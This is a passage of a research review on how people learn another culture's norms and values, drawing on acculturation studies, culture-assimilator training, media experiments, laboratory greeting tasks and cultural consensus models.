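The survey's respondents may have been rather different from the Vancouver sample. Immigrants who fill in questionnaires on the internet are probably comfortable online and in English, so the survey probably missed many people who moved late in life and never settled in. Including them would have flattened the line for late arrivals. The Vancouver sample may have contained too many of them, for the reason already given.

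Both results could also be right. A man who moves from Hong Kong to Vancouver at 45 can work, shop and make friends in Cantonese for the rest of his life. Someone who moves at the same age to an American town with few other Hong Kong immigrants has to deal with Americans every day, and may keep changing for longer. If so, the line for late arrivals in Vancouver is flat because they had little need to deal with other Canadians, and adults elsewhere would keep changing. Neither study can settle this. In both, people who arrive early end up identifying more with the country, and length of residence is enough to explain a good part of that.

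### What it takes to value something

A person's sense of belonging can grow over time without their values changing. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) offer an account of how people come to value something they were once indifferent to. They use terms from dynamic programming, a mathematical approach to decisions in which a person's choices depend on two kinds of knowledge. The transition function represents what she believes her actions will lead to, and the reward function represents how much she wants each outcome for its own sake. If opening the fridge leads to chocolate nine times out of ten, and chocolate is worth 10 to her, opening the fridge is worth 9, but only as a means of getting the chocolate.

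The engineer in Iran can learn to refuse her boss's coffee by updating only her transition function. She already wanted to avoid looking rude, and she learns that accepting at once has that effect. Her reward function would have to change for her to value the modesty itself. The employer in Peru who lets his Matsigenka workers leave at noon has also learned only about consequences. If workers became plentiful, he would presumably go back to insisting on a full day.

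Rigoli and Lennon describe two ways in which the reward function itself can change. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral repeatedly comes before something a person or animal already wants, and eventually becomes desirable in its own right. They cite an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off the sugar by giving it to them with a chemical that made them ill. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it repeatedly, so they must have wanted the cue for its own sake.

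This also happens when people see others being rewarded. In another experiment, some children did a task and saw a visual cue followed by a reward, while others only watched this happen to their peers. Afterwards both groups were more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue, even with no reward on offer. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that stories and rumours also let people learn from rewards and punishments that others received.

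The other way is imitation. Children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned them a plastic disc, and the discs made no difference to how well they did. After watching other children receive discs, they did better when they returned to a task that rewarded them with discs. Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and adopted that desire. That may be so, but the children might instead have reasoned that the discs must be good for something if everybody was collecting them, and so wanted them only as a means to something else. The researchers in the rat experiment ruled out that kind of explanation by spoiling the sugar, but the experiment with children had no equivalent step.

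Much of a child's life in a new country consists of such experiences. Teachers praise her for speaking up in class, and she sees other children win friends by being funny or independent. An adult newcomer has fewer such experiences, and decades of rewards have already reinforced the values he brought. Bunce's boarding-school pupils, whose own opinions were more like those of the Mestizos, fit this account well, though their families might have chosen the school because they already leaned toward Mestizo views.

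People prefer to imitate those who are similar to them, good at what they are doing, or high in status. Newcomers who feel that locals are nothing like them may therefore copy their compatriots. Rigoli and Lennon also argue that imitation usually slows changes in values, because most people still hold the old ones when circumstances change. They are writing about whole societies, and their example is the English textile trade at the start of the Industrial Revolution, where many employers kept to guild traditions. But something similar could happen within an immigrant neighbourhood. The simulations in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* likewise assume that migrants tend to conform to what most people around them do. How fast newcomers change would then depend a great deal on whom they count as the people around them.

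This is a theory about how values change, and nobody has tested it on migrants. Coming to value a plastic disc is very different from coming to believe that children should look after their elderly parents. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge that even in simpler cases, such as when someone copies a celebrity's haircut, psychologists do not know whether he has come to like the haircut or merely hopes that other people will like him. The rat experiment suggests that they could find out by removing the benefit and seeing whether the behaviour continues. For the engineer, that would mean watching whether she still turns down the first offer of coffee once she has left Iran and has nobody to impress.

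### Feelings and habits

An immigrant may know the expected answers to a questionnaire about values without holding those values. Feelings may be a better guide, because people tend to feel proud when they live up to a value they hold and ashamed when they don't. *Feeling right is feeling good* gives the example of a European American student and a Belgian student who both feel mainly pride when they receive applause, though the Belgian also feels embarrassed. A researcher who recorded only the strongest emotion would miss this difference.

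For that reason, *Feeling right is feeling good* compares a person's whole pattern of emotions in a situation with the average pattern of a group. The closer the match, the better the person's "emotional fit" with that group. De Leersnyder and colleagues have repeatedly found that people fit their own culture's average pattern better than another culture's, and that minority members fit the majority's pattern less well than majority members do.

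People more often feel proud or angry in societies that prize independence, and close to others or ashamed in societies that prize harmony. The evidence on migrants, as summarised in *Feeling 'Right' When You Feel Accepted*, suggests that their emotions may not fit the new society's pattern at first but can come to fit it in the right circumstances. Such a change would be more convincing evidence that they had come to hold the society's values than a different answer to a question about the importance of tradition, because few people know the average local pattern of emotion, let alone how to imitate it.

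But how well somebody fits depends on how researchers measure it. Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025), in *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, asked 100 Dutch-speaking Belgians and 100 Turkish migrants in Belgium to describe two pleasant and two unpleasant situations and to rate how strongly they had felt various emotions. The researchers measured fit once from the ratings and once from the kinds of words people used in their descriptions. The words separated the two groups better than the ratings did. The two measures of fit also did not match, so a migrant who reported feeling as Belgians do did not necessarily describe events as they do. There may therefore be no single moment at which somebody has "acculturated", since she might have picked up one habit fully and another hardly at all.

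There is some evidence that such habits can shift within a year or two of moving as an adult. People tend to remember a word better if they have just considered whether it describes them, and this effect is stronger in Westerners than in East Asians. Chinese people also tend to remember a word better after considering whether it describes somebody close to them, such as a parent. *Influence of acculturation on the ERP correlates of self- and other-referencing* (Gilliam, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which Gilliam and Gutchess followed Chinese students in the United States for 16 months. As the students' leanings towards American or Chinese culture changed, so did their use of these two strategies.

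Gilliam and Gutchess found no such link when they compared different students at a single point in time. Students differ so much to begin with that small changes get lost in this kind of comparison, which is a good reason to follow the same people over time. The link does not show which change came first, though, and remembering words about oneself is at most distantly related to valuing independence.

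### Within one life and between generations

*How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2016) measured values and habits of thought in three groups of people in East London. W.E.I.R.D. stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that most psychologists have studied. The first generation were 108 people who had grown up in Bangladesh until at least the age of 14. The second generation were 79 people who had grown up in Britain, nearly all of them born there, and whose parents had grown up in Bangladesh. The third group were 99 British residents with British-born parents.

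One questionnaire measured collectivism, and included the statement that parents and children should stay together as much as possible. In another task, people rated explanations for somebody's behaviour. For example, they read that the sprinter Ben Johnson took steroids before the Olympics, then rated how far his ambition and the competitiveness of athletics each explained it. To show how close they were to the person who mattered most to them, they chose one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees.

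| Measure (1 to 7) | First generation | Second generation | Non-migrants | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 | 43% |
| Explaining behaviour by the situation | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 37% |
| Explaining behaviour by character | 4.94 | 5.14 | 5.27 | 61% |
| Closeness to one other person | 4.93 | 4.84 | 4.18 | 12% |

The last column gives the distance between the first and second generations as a share of the distance between the first generation and the non-migrants. Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain originally printed two of the closeness averages the wrong way round, and the table uses the values from their *Correction* (2018). The percentages are rough, and the researchers could clearly distinguish the second generation from both other groups only on collectivism.

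The groups did not differ in how highly they rated themselves, how they sorted objects or how they drew a landscape, so the migrants had nothing to learn on these measures. Earlier studies had found differences between East Asians and North Americans on all three. First-generation Bangladeshi migrants in Britain also did not need to become more individualistic to fit in, since they already scored slightly higher on individualism than non-migrants (5.25 against 4.98), perhaps because it takes some independence of mind to emigrate.

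Growing up in Britain seems to have moved the second generation about two-fifths of the way towards their non-migrant neighbours on collectivism, even though their family lives had changed little. They saw about seven relatives in an average week, as the first generation did, while the non-migrants saw three. Most of them spoke Bengali, and they were far more religious than the non-migrants.

Mesoudi and colleagues compared statistical models to work out where each trait comes from. Some models used indicators of influence from parents and relatives, such as family contact and religiosity, and others used indicators of influence from the wider society, such as schooling and British media. The researchers ranked the models by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for using more predictors. For individualism, the wider-society model ranked well ahead. For collectivism, the best model combined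 the participant's own country of birth with that of the parents, and people who saw more of their families were more collectivistic. This suggests that the family slows the change in collectivism. But the indicators are crude, as the researchers admit. Parents' birthplace also reflects the influence of mosques, neighbours and community leaders, and people who already think of themselves as individualists may read more newspapers.

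Mesoudi and colleagues also gave the British Bangladeshis the acculturation index that Cheung and colleagues had used, so identification can be compared directly with values. The second generation identified with British culture more than the first did (5.27 against 4.51 out of 7). British Bangladeshis who identified more with Britain were less individualistic, and therefore a little closer to the non-migrants. The researchers report no such link for collectivism, on which the groups differed most, or for closeness or the two kinds of explanation. These analyses were exploratory, and a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Still, a rising score on this index is poor evidence that someone is coming to share the locals' values, which limits what can be concluded about values from the Vancouver result.

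It is harder to tell how much the first generation had changed. They had moved to Britain at an average age of about 22 and had lived there for some 18 years, but they were still much more collectivistic than the non-migrants. Those who had moved at older ages were more collectivistic, and Mesoudi and colleagues also mention a small decline in collectivism with time spent in Britain, so adults probably do change somewhat. The study cannot test whether 14 is a turning point, because the researchers used that age, taken from Cheung and colleagues, to define their groups.

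It also lacks a starting point, because nobody measured these people before they left. Bangladeshis who stayed behind might score higher or lower than the emigrants. If the emigrants started at 6.5, they moved about a fifth of the way to the non-migrants' 5.45, but if they started at 6.3, they hardly moved. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they emigrate and again years later to know which is closer to the truth.

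The change between generations is better established, although the evidence comes from one community and the generations compared were not actual parents and their children. Mesoudi and colleagues note that earlier studies of reasoning style and how highly people rate themselves, mostly in East Asian families in North America, also tended to place the second generation between their parents and the locals. People raised in a country from birth, with local schools and friends, can therefore still differ from their neighbours in what they value, even when they know the rules as well as anyone. For adults who move, this evidence supports at most a partial shift over decades, which is slow compared with the weeks or months newcomers usually take to learn to manage daily life.

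## How much can people learn from reading and video without living there?

People who have never set foot in a country can learn something about its norms from books about its customs or from its films and television. In the 1960s, American psychologists with military research contracts developed the culture assimilator, a kind of book meant to teach another culture in a few hours. Fiedler, Mitchell and Triandis (1970) explain how it works in *The Culture Assimilator*. The learner reads a short story about an encounter between people from two cultures and picks one of four explanations for what happened. She then turns to a page that tells her whether she was right and why. If she was wrong, she rereads the story and chooses again.

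In one story from the Thai version, an administrator arrives an hour late for an appointment with two assistants. They are very angry but don't show it, and he starts work without apologising. The learner has to choose what is most significant about the incident. The wrong answers are that the assistants are extremely good at hiding their feelings, that the administrator hasn't noticed the time, and that Thais see nothing unusual in what happened. The correct answer is that Thai subordinates must be polite to their superiors no matter what happens. A reader who answers that the administrator hadn't noticed the time is told that this is "a very poor choice", and that he was probably pretending.

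The story came from an American student in Thailand whose teachers kept turning up late. He asked his Thai classmates whether this bothered them. They said it did, but that they would never show their feelings to a professor. The student learned this only after several teachers had been late and his classmates had answered him frankly, but a reader can learn it from the story in a couple of minutes. An assimilator contains 75 to 100 such stories, so its readers avoid most of the waiting between examples that slows a newcomer down.

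Fiedler and colleagues estimate that an assimilator takes about 800 hours to prepare. The writers ask Americans and locals about encounters that changed how they felt about the other group, write these up as stories, and show them to people from the target culture. They keep only the stories for which a high percentage choose the same explanation. This makes the feedback more trustworthy, but it leaves out any norm that locals disagree about. For example, if a third of Thais think a late professor should apologise, a reader won't learn that from the book.

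### What an hour of reading teaches

Aoki (1992), in *Effects of the Culture Assimilator on Cross-Cultural Understanding and Attitudes*, tested an assimilator about Japan on 41 American college students, none of whom had lived there. She randomly assigned them either to read it, which took an hour on average, or to go straight to the tests. One test had 15 new stories and gave no feedback. The readers chose the right explanation for 12.45 of them on average, and the other students for 7.38. The readers' average was about two-thirds of the way from the other students' average to a perfect score. Guessing would have produced a score of 3 or 4, so the students who hadn't read the assimilator already knew something, or could rule out some explanations by common sense.

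The test favoured the readers, because Aoki wrote both the training stories and the test stories in the same format, and the students took the test straight after reading. She did not check how much they remembered a month later. But the readers also did better when Aoki asked everyone to explain another incident in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Two raters gave the readers an average of 6.37 and the other students 3.78, on a scale where the lowest possible score was 3.

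The students' feelings about Japan changed less than their knowledge of it. The readers' attitudes to Japanese culture were not reliably more favourable than the other students', but the readers said they would accept closer relationships with Japanese people, scoring 11.75 against the others' 17.47 on a scale from 7 (most accepting) to 49. None of the tests measured whether the students had adopted any Japanese values, and an hour's reading is unlikely to have that effect.

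People who can explain a custom on paper may still be unable to act on it. Landis, Hulgus and Brislin (1983) tested this in *Attributional training vs contact in acculturative learning*, with 45 white male students in the United States who were learning about Black American culture. They randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read a 40-item assimilator. In another, each student spent half an hour with a Black partner, role-playing three conversations and then discussing them. Two more groups did both, in opposite orders, and a control group chatted about topics such as school.

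Everyone then took a ten-item knowledge test. A week later, each student played a Black person in three filmed scenes with a white actor. Two Black judges, who did not know how each student had trained, rated how accurate the portrayal was.

| Training | Knowledge test | Acting, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, then contact | Better than control | Best |
| Contact, then reading | Better than control | In between |
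| Contact only | Better than control | In between |
| Reading only | Better than control | No better than control |

The trained groups did not differ detectably on the knowledge test. Half an hour with one person may therefore teach about as much as 40 stories, although a study this small could easily have missed a difference. Landis and colleagues found no significant relationship between a student's score on the knowledge test and how well he acted.

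Playing a Black character is an odd measure of conduct, because a student might do a convincing impression without getting on any better with Black colleagues. The students who had met a Black partner had also practised role-playing, which may be why they did better than those who only read. But practice can't explain why students who read first and then met someone did better than students who only met someone, since both groups had the same amount of it. Reading seems to have helped once students could try out what they had read. Landis and colleagues think that people who go into an encounter without new explanations to try out become anxious and learn less, but their anxiety measurements only partly supported this.

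### Does training help people once they are abroad?

The developers of the assimilator wanted it to help people work overseas, not just pass tests. In *Culture Training*, Mitchell, Dossett and colleagues (1971) reviewed seven trials that compared the assimilator's readers with people who received other training or none. In the two trials with cadets, the control group studied geography for the same amount of time.

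| Who took part | Relations or adjustment | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 US cadets leading Arab students | Better on two tasks out of three | No clear difference |
| 32 US cadets leading Thai and other Asian students | Better, according to the Thais | No clear difference |
| 48 Americans in Tehran | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| 265 young US volunteers in Honduras | Better | Better |
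| 51 US advisers in Thailand | Slightly better, by their own account | Better, by their own account |
| 76 US soldiers in Greece | Better, by their own account | Mixed, by their own account |
| Peace Corps volunteers in Thailand | Better | No clear difference |

These results are encouraging but not very strong. The reviewers had done most of the research on the assimilator themselves, and the advisers and soldiers rated themselves. The advisers also liked the assimilator better than the essays the comparison group read, and people who enjoy a course may be more likely to think it helped them.

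The experiment with Thai students is more convincing, because the people who judged the cadets did not know who had read what. Each cadet supervised a pair of students, one Thai and one from another Asian country, while they built a toy building. The Thais thought the cadets who had read the Thai assimilator were better at the personal side of the job, but the other students noticed little difference. If the book had only made the cadets friendlier or more patient, both groups of students should have noticed. The cadets had apparently learned something specific to Thailand, although their teams did not build more efficiently.

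In Tehran, the readers learned significantly more of the material than the people who had studied geography, but overall their groups didn't work together better or achieve more. Knowing Iranian customs may not help much with a task that depends mostly on other skills. The Honduras assimilator, which did improve performance, included many incidents from the volunteers' actual work, such as conflicts in clinics. Fiedler and colleagues were surprised that the assimilator helped returning volunteers more than first-timers. Perhaps the returning volunteers remembered awkward moments they could now make sense of.

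Later reviews cover many more trials but are less informative about reading, because they combine it with other kinds of training. Chenyang (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the impact of cross-cultural training*, pooled 37 samples with 7,040 trainees. Training had a medium effect on adjustment and smaller effects on job performance and "cultural intelligence", a person's general ability to deal with other cultures. The estimate for job performance depended on who rated it.

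Earlier meta-analyses also found that trained people did better at work. Deshpande and Viswesvaran (1992), in *Is cross-cultural training of expatriate managers effective*, estimated a correlation of 0.35 between training and job performance, and Morris and Robie (2001) estimated 0.26. If half of a company's expatriates had training, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about 60% of the trained group performed better than the typical expatriate, compared with 40% of the untrained group. That is a worthwhile gain, particularly for a few hours' work. But the reviews mostly cover how comfortable people feel and how well they do their jobs, rather than how many norms they have learned.

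Comparing trainees only with their own earlier scores can also make a course look more successful than it was. Kovacova and Eckert (2017) taught one group of students about a culture through instruction ("didactic" training) and another through activities ("experiential" training). On a new case study, the didactic group did better than it had before the course on four measures, including knowledge of the specific culture. But after the course it scored significantly higher than an untrained control group only on empathy, while the experiential group scored significantly higher than the control group on both knowledge and empathy. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

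### Soap operas, cable television and radio

Television reaches far more people than any training course, and viewers usually aren't trying to learn anything from it. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied Brazil, where soap operas showed families that were much smaller than real ones. Globo, the network that made most of them, reached different parts of the country at different times. The researchers used census data for 1970–1991 to find out whether women had fewer children once they could receive the signal. Brazilian families were getting smaller anyway, so the researchers needed to compare areas that received Globo with areas it had not yet reached.

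Women in areas that received Globo's signal were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle and later years of childbearing, so women were probably stopping earlier rather than starting later. The researchers found no sign that the result arose because Globo expanded first into places where fertility was about to fall for other reasons. The names parents chose for their children suggested that the novelas themselves had an influence, not just television in general.

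The census shows that people's behaviour changed, but not why. Some women may have come to value a small family for its own sake. Others may have wanted fewer children all along and learned from the novelas that this was acceptable, or noticed that the characters with small families were richer. The women were also watching programmes from their own country, and their neighbours had seen the same episodes, so the study is only indirect evidence about what a foreigner could learn from video.

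In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) surveyed women in 180 Indian villages about their attitudes and behavior over three years, during which 21 of the villages got cable television. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a son. They also reported having more say in household decisions, and they had fewer children.

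These women's answers changed within a year or two of getting cable television, which suggests that their beliefs changed. But a woman who has watched many city families on television may also have a better idea of what an educated interviewer wants to hear. She would then have learned a norm about how to answer, and might think the same as before about wife-beating. Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data and questioned the conclusions, partly because of how Jensen and Oster had combined the answers into measures of attitudes and autonomy. Jensen and Oster published a reply defending their findings. The fall in births is harder to explain as the result of polite answers, but it has the same ambiguity as the Brazilian result.

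*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) describes an experiment in Rwanda that better separated belief from knowledge of norms. Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas for a year. One was about two communities in conflict and carried messages about prejudice, violence and trauma, and the other was about health. Paluck then asked listeners what they believed and what they thought people around them did or ought to do.

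The programme about conflict changed what listeners thought the norms were on matters such as marrying into another group, trusting others and disagreeing openly, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. It also changed their behaviour. At the end of the year, each group received a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. Groups that had listened to the health programme tended to leave the stereo and cassettes with a local official. Groups that had listened to the programme about conflict argued more about what to do, and were more likely to suggest looking after them together.

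This is the best evidence of the three that a broadcast can change people's perceptions of norms and their behaviour without changing their values much. But Paluck measured whether listeners' perceptions of the norms had changed, not whether they had become more accurate. People also listened in groups, where they could hear a neighbour laugh at a character or agree with him, so they may have learned some of what they did about local norms from each other rather than from the radio. Somebody listening alone in another country would have missed that.

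### Americanised without leaving Jamaica

Some people seem to take on parts of a distant culture without moving there, which Ferguson and Bornstein (2012) call "remote acculturation". They studied adolescents and their mothers in Jamaica, and classed 33% of the adolescents and 11% of the mothers as "Americanized". The Americanized adolescents were more oriented towards American culture than other Jamaican adolescents, felt less obliged to their families, and had more conflict with their parents.

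The difference in family obligations suggests that more than the adolescents' taste in television had changed. But Ferguson and Bornstein studied the families at a single point in time, and teenagers who already find family duties tiresome may be drawn to American programmes whose characters have few of them. These adolescents had also not learned about America only from a screen, since Jamaica has American tourists and many Jamaicans have relatives in the United States. Nor does the study show how well they knew American norms, because someone can feel American and still be wrong about how American families behave.

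### What a book or a screen leaves out

An assimilator gives feedback only on the reader's choice among four prewritten explanations. In Thailand, the cadet would have to notice that something had happened, think of an explanation himself and decide what to do before the moment passed. A reader who knows that she should refuse an Iranian host's first offer of tea can still refuse too stiffly or give in too soon. She might see her mistake in the host's face, but she couldn't learn of it from a book. Television gives even less feedback, and a viewer who misunderstands a scene usually goes on misunderstanding it. In laboratory experiments, people can learn unwritten rules by being told after each attempt whether it was right, but someone watching a film makes no attempts that could be corrected.

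Writers also choose events because they are interesting. Someone who learned about Brazilian families from novelas in the 1970s would have thought they were much smaller than they were. Assimilators have a similar bias, because their stories begin with encounters that somebody found upsetting, pleasant or baffling. After reading a hundred stories about misunderstandings, a reader might expect Thailand to be stranger than it is. Mitchell and colleagues admit that they concentrated on the differences between cultures, and suggest that it might be better to start from shared values and present customs as different ways of reaching similar goals.

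Other norms never appear in books because they are too obvious to mention. Fiedler and colleagues deliberately leave out whatever the two cultures have in common, since it is unlikely to cause trouble. The intended readers already know these shared norms, but other readers may not, so each pair of cultures needs its own assimilator. A Thai assimilator for Americans doesn't need to explain a custom that Thais and Americans share, but a reader from Iran might need to be told about it. Books and films made for a local audience leave out still more. This makes learning harder for language models as well as people, since the models also learn from text that mostly wasn't written to explain things to outsiders.

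The best-known comparison of live and recorded teaching is *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), a study of nine-month-old American babies. Some of the babies spent 12 short sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read and played with them. Afterwards, they were better at telling apart two Mandarin speech sounds than babies who had heard only English. Other babies watched or heard recordings of the same speakers for the same amount of time, and did no better than the English-only group.

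This result does not carry over directly to adults learning norms. Babies can't read or decide to pay attention because they will need what they learn, and telling two sounds apart is very different from knowing when to apologise. Aoki's students learned a good deal from an hour with a book and nobody to talk to. Still, the experiment with babies shows that people can learn a great deal from material taught in person and nothing from the same material when it is recorded. One possible reason is that a live speaker reacts to the learner, which a recording can't do for babies or adults.

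None of these studies gave the same test to people who had read about a place, watched its television or lived there. Landis and colleagues came closest by comparing reading with contact, but half an hour with one person is much less exposure than living in a society. Researchers could adapt the method Bunce used in Peru. They could have Americans spend an hour with an assimilator, a month watching Thai soap operas or a year in Bangkok, and then pay them to guess how Thais had answered a set of questions. From the results, they could estimate how many weeks in Bangkok teach as much as the hour of reading.

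## How many examples does it take to learn an unwritten norm?

Researchers who study migrants usually know how many months someone has lived abroad, but not how many times that person has watched a local turn down a drink or seen a host wince. Psychologists can count such encounters by simulating them in a laboratory. They have put people through dozens of simulated encounters in an unfamiliar culture, told them after each choice whether locals would agree, and recorded how their accuracy changed.

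### Fifty favours and eighty greetings

Madan, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Reactivity and Sociocultural Learning*, used two tasks of this kind with students in Singapore. In a pilot study, 59 students read 50 situations that American college students had experienced, and had to learn to decide as Americans would. In one situation, a teammate in a gym locker room wants you to play basketball for a $10 bet. You would rather not, and he hopes to win your money. After each choice to give in or refuse, the students saw whether they had gained or lost 100 points. The answer key came from other American students, who had rated whether giving in would turn out well or badly. Giving in was correct in 48% of the situations, so nobody could do well by always agreeing or always refusing.

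The students chose correctly 55.1% of the time, and on average they were no better at the end than at the start. They had some reason to try, since the best performer would win 50 Singapore dollars. But each situation was a different combination of place, relationship, choice and motive, and fifty examples were apparently too few to work out what the correct answers had in common.

The other task was much simpler. Participants imagined that they had moved to Kyrgyzstan and had to learn when to greet people with a wave and when to nod. They saw 80 photographs of different people, each with a line such as "This person is inside during the day and sitting." The researchers' invented rule was to wave outdoors and nod indoors. They gave false feedback on 20% of trials to imitate the inconsistency of real encounters, but scored everyone against the true rule.

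| Task | Participants | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 American situations | 59 | 55% | 55% |
| 80 greetings | 43 | 66% | 68% |
| 80 greetings | 175 | 66% | 74% |
| 80 greetings | About half of 172 | 59% | 63% |
| 80 greetings, with pauses to rate stress | 99 | 62% | 63% |

These percentages are for a typical participant and come from trend lines that Madan and colleagues fitted to the answers. Only the group of 175 improved by clearly more than chance. The researchers point out that the trend lines don't show when people improved, because people made no gains in the first 10 or 20 trials, while they were trying out different rules, and improved once they had narrowed them down. Scores also varied widely between people. In the group of 43, the standard deviation was 13 points, whereas luck alone would produce about 5.

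This is poor performance for such a simple rule. Suppose a learner knows that exactly one of the three details (time of day, indoors or outdoors, sitting or standing) decides the greeting. She has six possible rules to choose from, because either value of each detail could be the one that calls for a wave. If she always picks the rule that has matched the most feedback so far, she will have the right one about nine times in ten after 20 trials, even though a fifth of the feedback is false. If all the feedback were true, she would need only about five trials.

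The participants did not know that only one detail mattered, and the photographs gave them other things to consider, such as whether the person was a man or a woman. They may also have given up on the right rule too easily. The false feedback contradicted even the right rule about once every five trials. Someone who dropped a rule whenever the feedback contradicted it, then picked another at random, would be right about 63% of the time across the six rules and would never improve. Most of the groups scored close to that, though this doesn't prove that they learned this way. If they did, noisy feedback harms impatient learners far more than patient ones.

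Some participants may also have had a head start. Madan and colleagues gave the other half of the 172 students an identical puzzle about classifying invented objects called Greebles. These students started at about 54%, lower than those learning greetings, perhaps because many people would guess that a wave suits the outdoors but nobody has expectations about Greebles.

Madan and colleagues cite a study in which 91 Singaporean students did the greeting task before going on exchange. Those who learned faster later reported better social adjustment abroad. This is some evidence that the task measures a skill relevant to living abroad, although self-reported adjustment is a weak test of what someone knows about local norms.

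These studies mainly aimed to find out who learns faster. People whose cortisol (a stress hormone) rose more after they held a hand in ice water improved more on the greetings, as did people who described themselves as easily stressed. Madan and colleagues think that such people find negative feedback more unpleasant and so try harder to avoid it. But the direct link did not appear in the group of 99, perhaps because the researchers kept interrupting them to ask about stress. In a separate American study, easily stressed people got worse at classifying Greebles. Beliefs may also matter. In *Learning the Norms of a New Culture*, Madan, Savani and Morris (2019) report faster learning among people who thought they could improve their ability to learn new cultures.

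### Noticing patterns and reasoning about rules

*Experiential learning of cultural norms* (Savani and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies in which participants decided whether to go along with requests in situations from a foreign culture. Participants improved more with practice if they had more "implicit aptitude", which includes the ability to recognise patterns without working them out consciously. Those who were better at reasoning did not improve more than others.

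In three further studies of greetings, implicit aptitude mattered most when the researchers made it hard to reason, by using several cues at once, flashing the feedback too briefly for people to notice it consciously, or making the feedback inconsistent. Implicit aptitude mattered less in a seventh study, where they delayed the feedback, which makes it harder to associate an action with its result.

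The finding about reasoning is uncertain because the first three of these studies may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from reasoning ability. Madan and colleagues describe their planned sample of 52 as 30% larger than the samples in those studies, which implies about 40 people in each. With 40 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.31 to be statistically significant.

In MIT Sloan's *New research suggests that employees with high implicit aptitude learn new cultural norms faster* (2022), Savani and his co-authors suggest, based on these results, that instruction may do little for people posted abroad and that they would do better to eat and socialise with locals. The results don't support this advice, because the experiments compared people with different aptitudes, and none of the seven compared instruction with experience. The American students who read a culture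 assimilator for an hour learned a good deal about Japan, and in the study by Landis and colleagues, reading helped people get more out of contact.

Mistakes seem to be especially useful to learners. In *Metacognition fosters cultural learning*, Morris, Savani and Fincher (2019) found that people who tend to monitor their own thinking learned local norms faster, whether the feedback was reliable or noisy. They were also more surprised by their errors, which seemed to explain part of their advantage. In another experiment, participants learned faster when the researchers prompted them to pause after a wrong answer, but not when the prompt came after a right one. Prompts that just gave people a break worked better than instructions to reason about what had happened.

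When a learner chooses between two options, "wrong" and "correct" carry the same information, because either one tells her which option was right. An ideal learner would therefore learn equally from both. People apparently learn more from "wrong", so a newcomer who plays safe and makes few mistakes may learn less than she could.

Heyes (2023) theorizes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that people learn norms in both of these ways because norm learning depends on two sets of processes. Implicit processes, such as learning from reward and punishment, are genetically inherited, do many other jobs, and exist in other animals too. Explicit processes consist of reasoning about rules and other people's minds, and children learn them from the people around them. Many researchers believe instead that humans inherit mental machinery that evolved specifically for norms.

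Part of Heyes's evidence comes from brain studies in which adults judged how attractive a face was, or how good a piece of music was, and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Learning which of two options a group prefers also depends on the same dopamine mechanisms as learning which of two boxes earns points. These experiments concerned shared tastes more than rules about right and wrong, but Heyes argues that people do not separate the two very well. In one study she cites, children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listens to a certain kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to something else.

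*How we learn social norms* distinguishes between copying whatever is most common in a group and choosing actions according to the feedback that others receive. Copying gives a newcomer many more examples, because most of the behaviour she sees attracts no approval or disapproval. But if she assumes that common behaviour is correct, she will sometimes be wrong, like a visitor who sees a dirty garage and concludes that littering is fine.

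Learning a norm explicitly can be faster still. If a colleague tells the engineer in Iran that nobody accepts the first offer, she learns from one sentence what she might otherwise need dozens of offers of coffee to work out.

### How many informants a perfect learner needs

But the colleague could be mistaken. Anthropologists face this problem when they interview people about a culture without knowing who is well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a mathematical model that uses only the informants' answers to estimate both the correct answers and how much each informant knows. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the test-takers' answers.

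In the simplest version, with yes/no questions, an informant knows a proportion *D* of the answers and guesses the rest. She gets half of her guesses right, so her chance of being right is

*D* + (1 − *D*)/2 = (1 + *D*)/2.

An informant who knows half of the answers is therefore right 75% of the time. If two informants answer independently, the chance that they give the same answer is

(1 + *D*₁*D*₂)/2.

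Well-informed people therefore agree with each other more often than badly informed people do. Say Ali and Maryam agree on 82% of questions, and each of them agrees with Reza on 66%. The 82% means that Ali's *D* times Maryam's is 0.64, and the 66% means that Reza's *D* times either of theirs is 0.32, so Ali and Maryam each know 80% of the answers and Reza knows 40%. A newcomer could work this out without knowing any of the answers, and could then trust Ali over Reza.

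Even without weighting anyone's answer, she can do well by following the majority.

| Each informant knows | One informant is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the answers | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 50% of the answers | 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% of the answers | 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four informants in familiar areas of culture. The same arithmetic applies to locals' reactions. If each reaction is right 80% of the time, as the feedback was in the greeting task, the majority of five reactions to the same behaviour is right 94% of the time.

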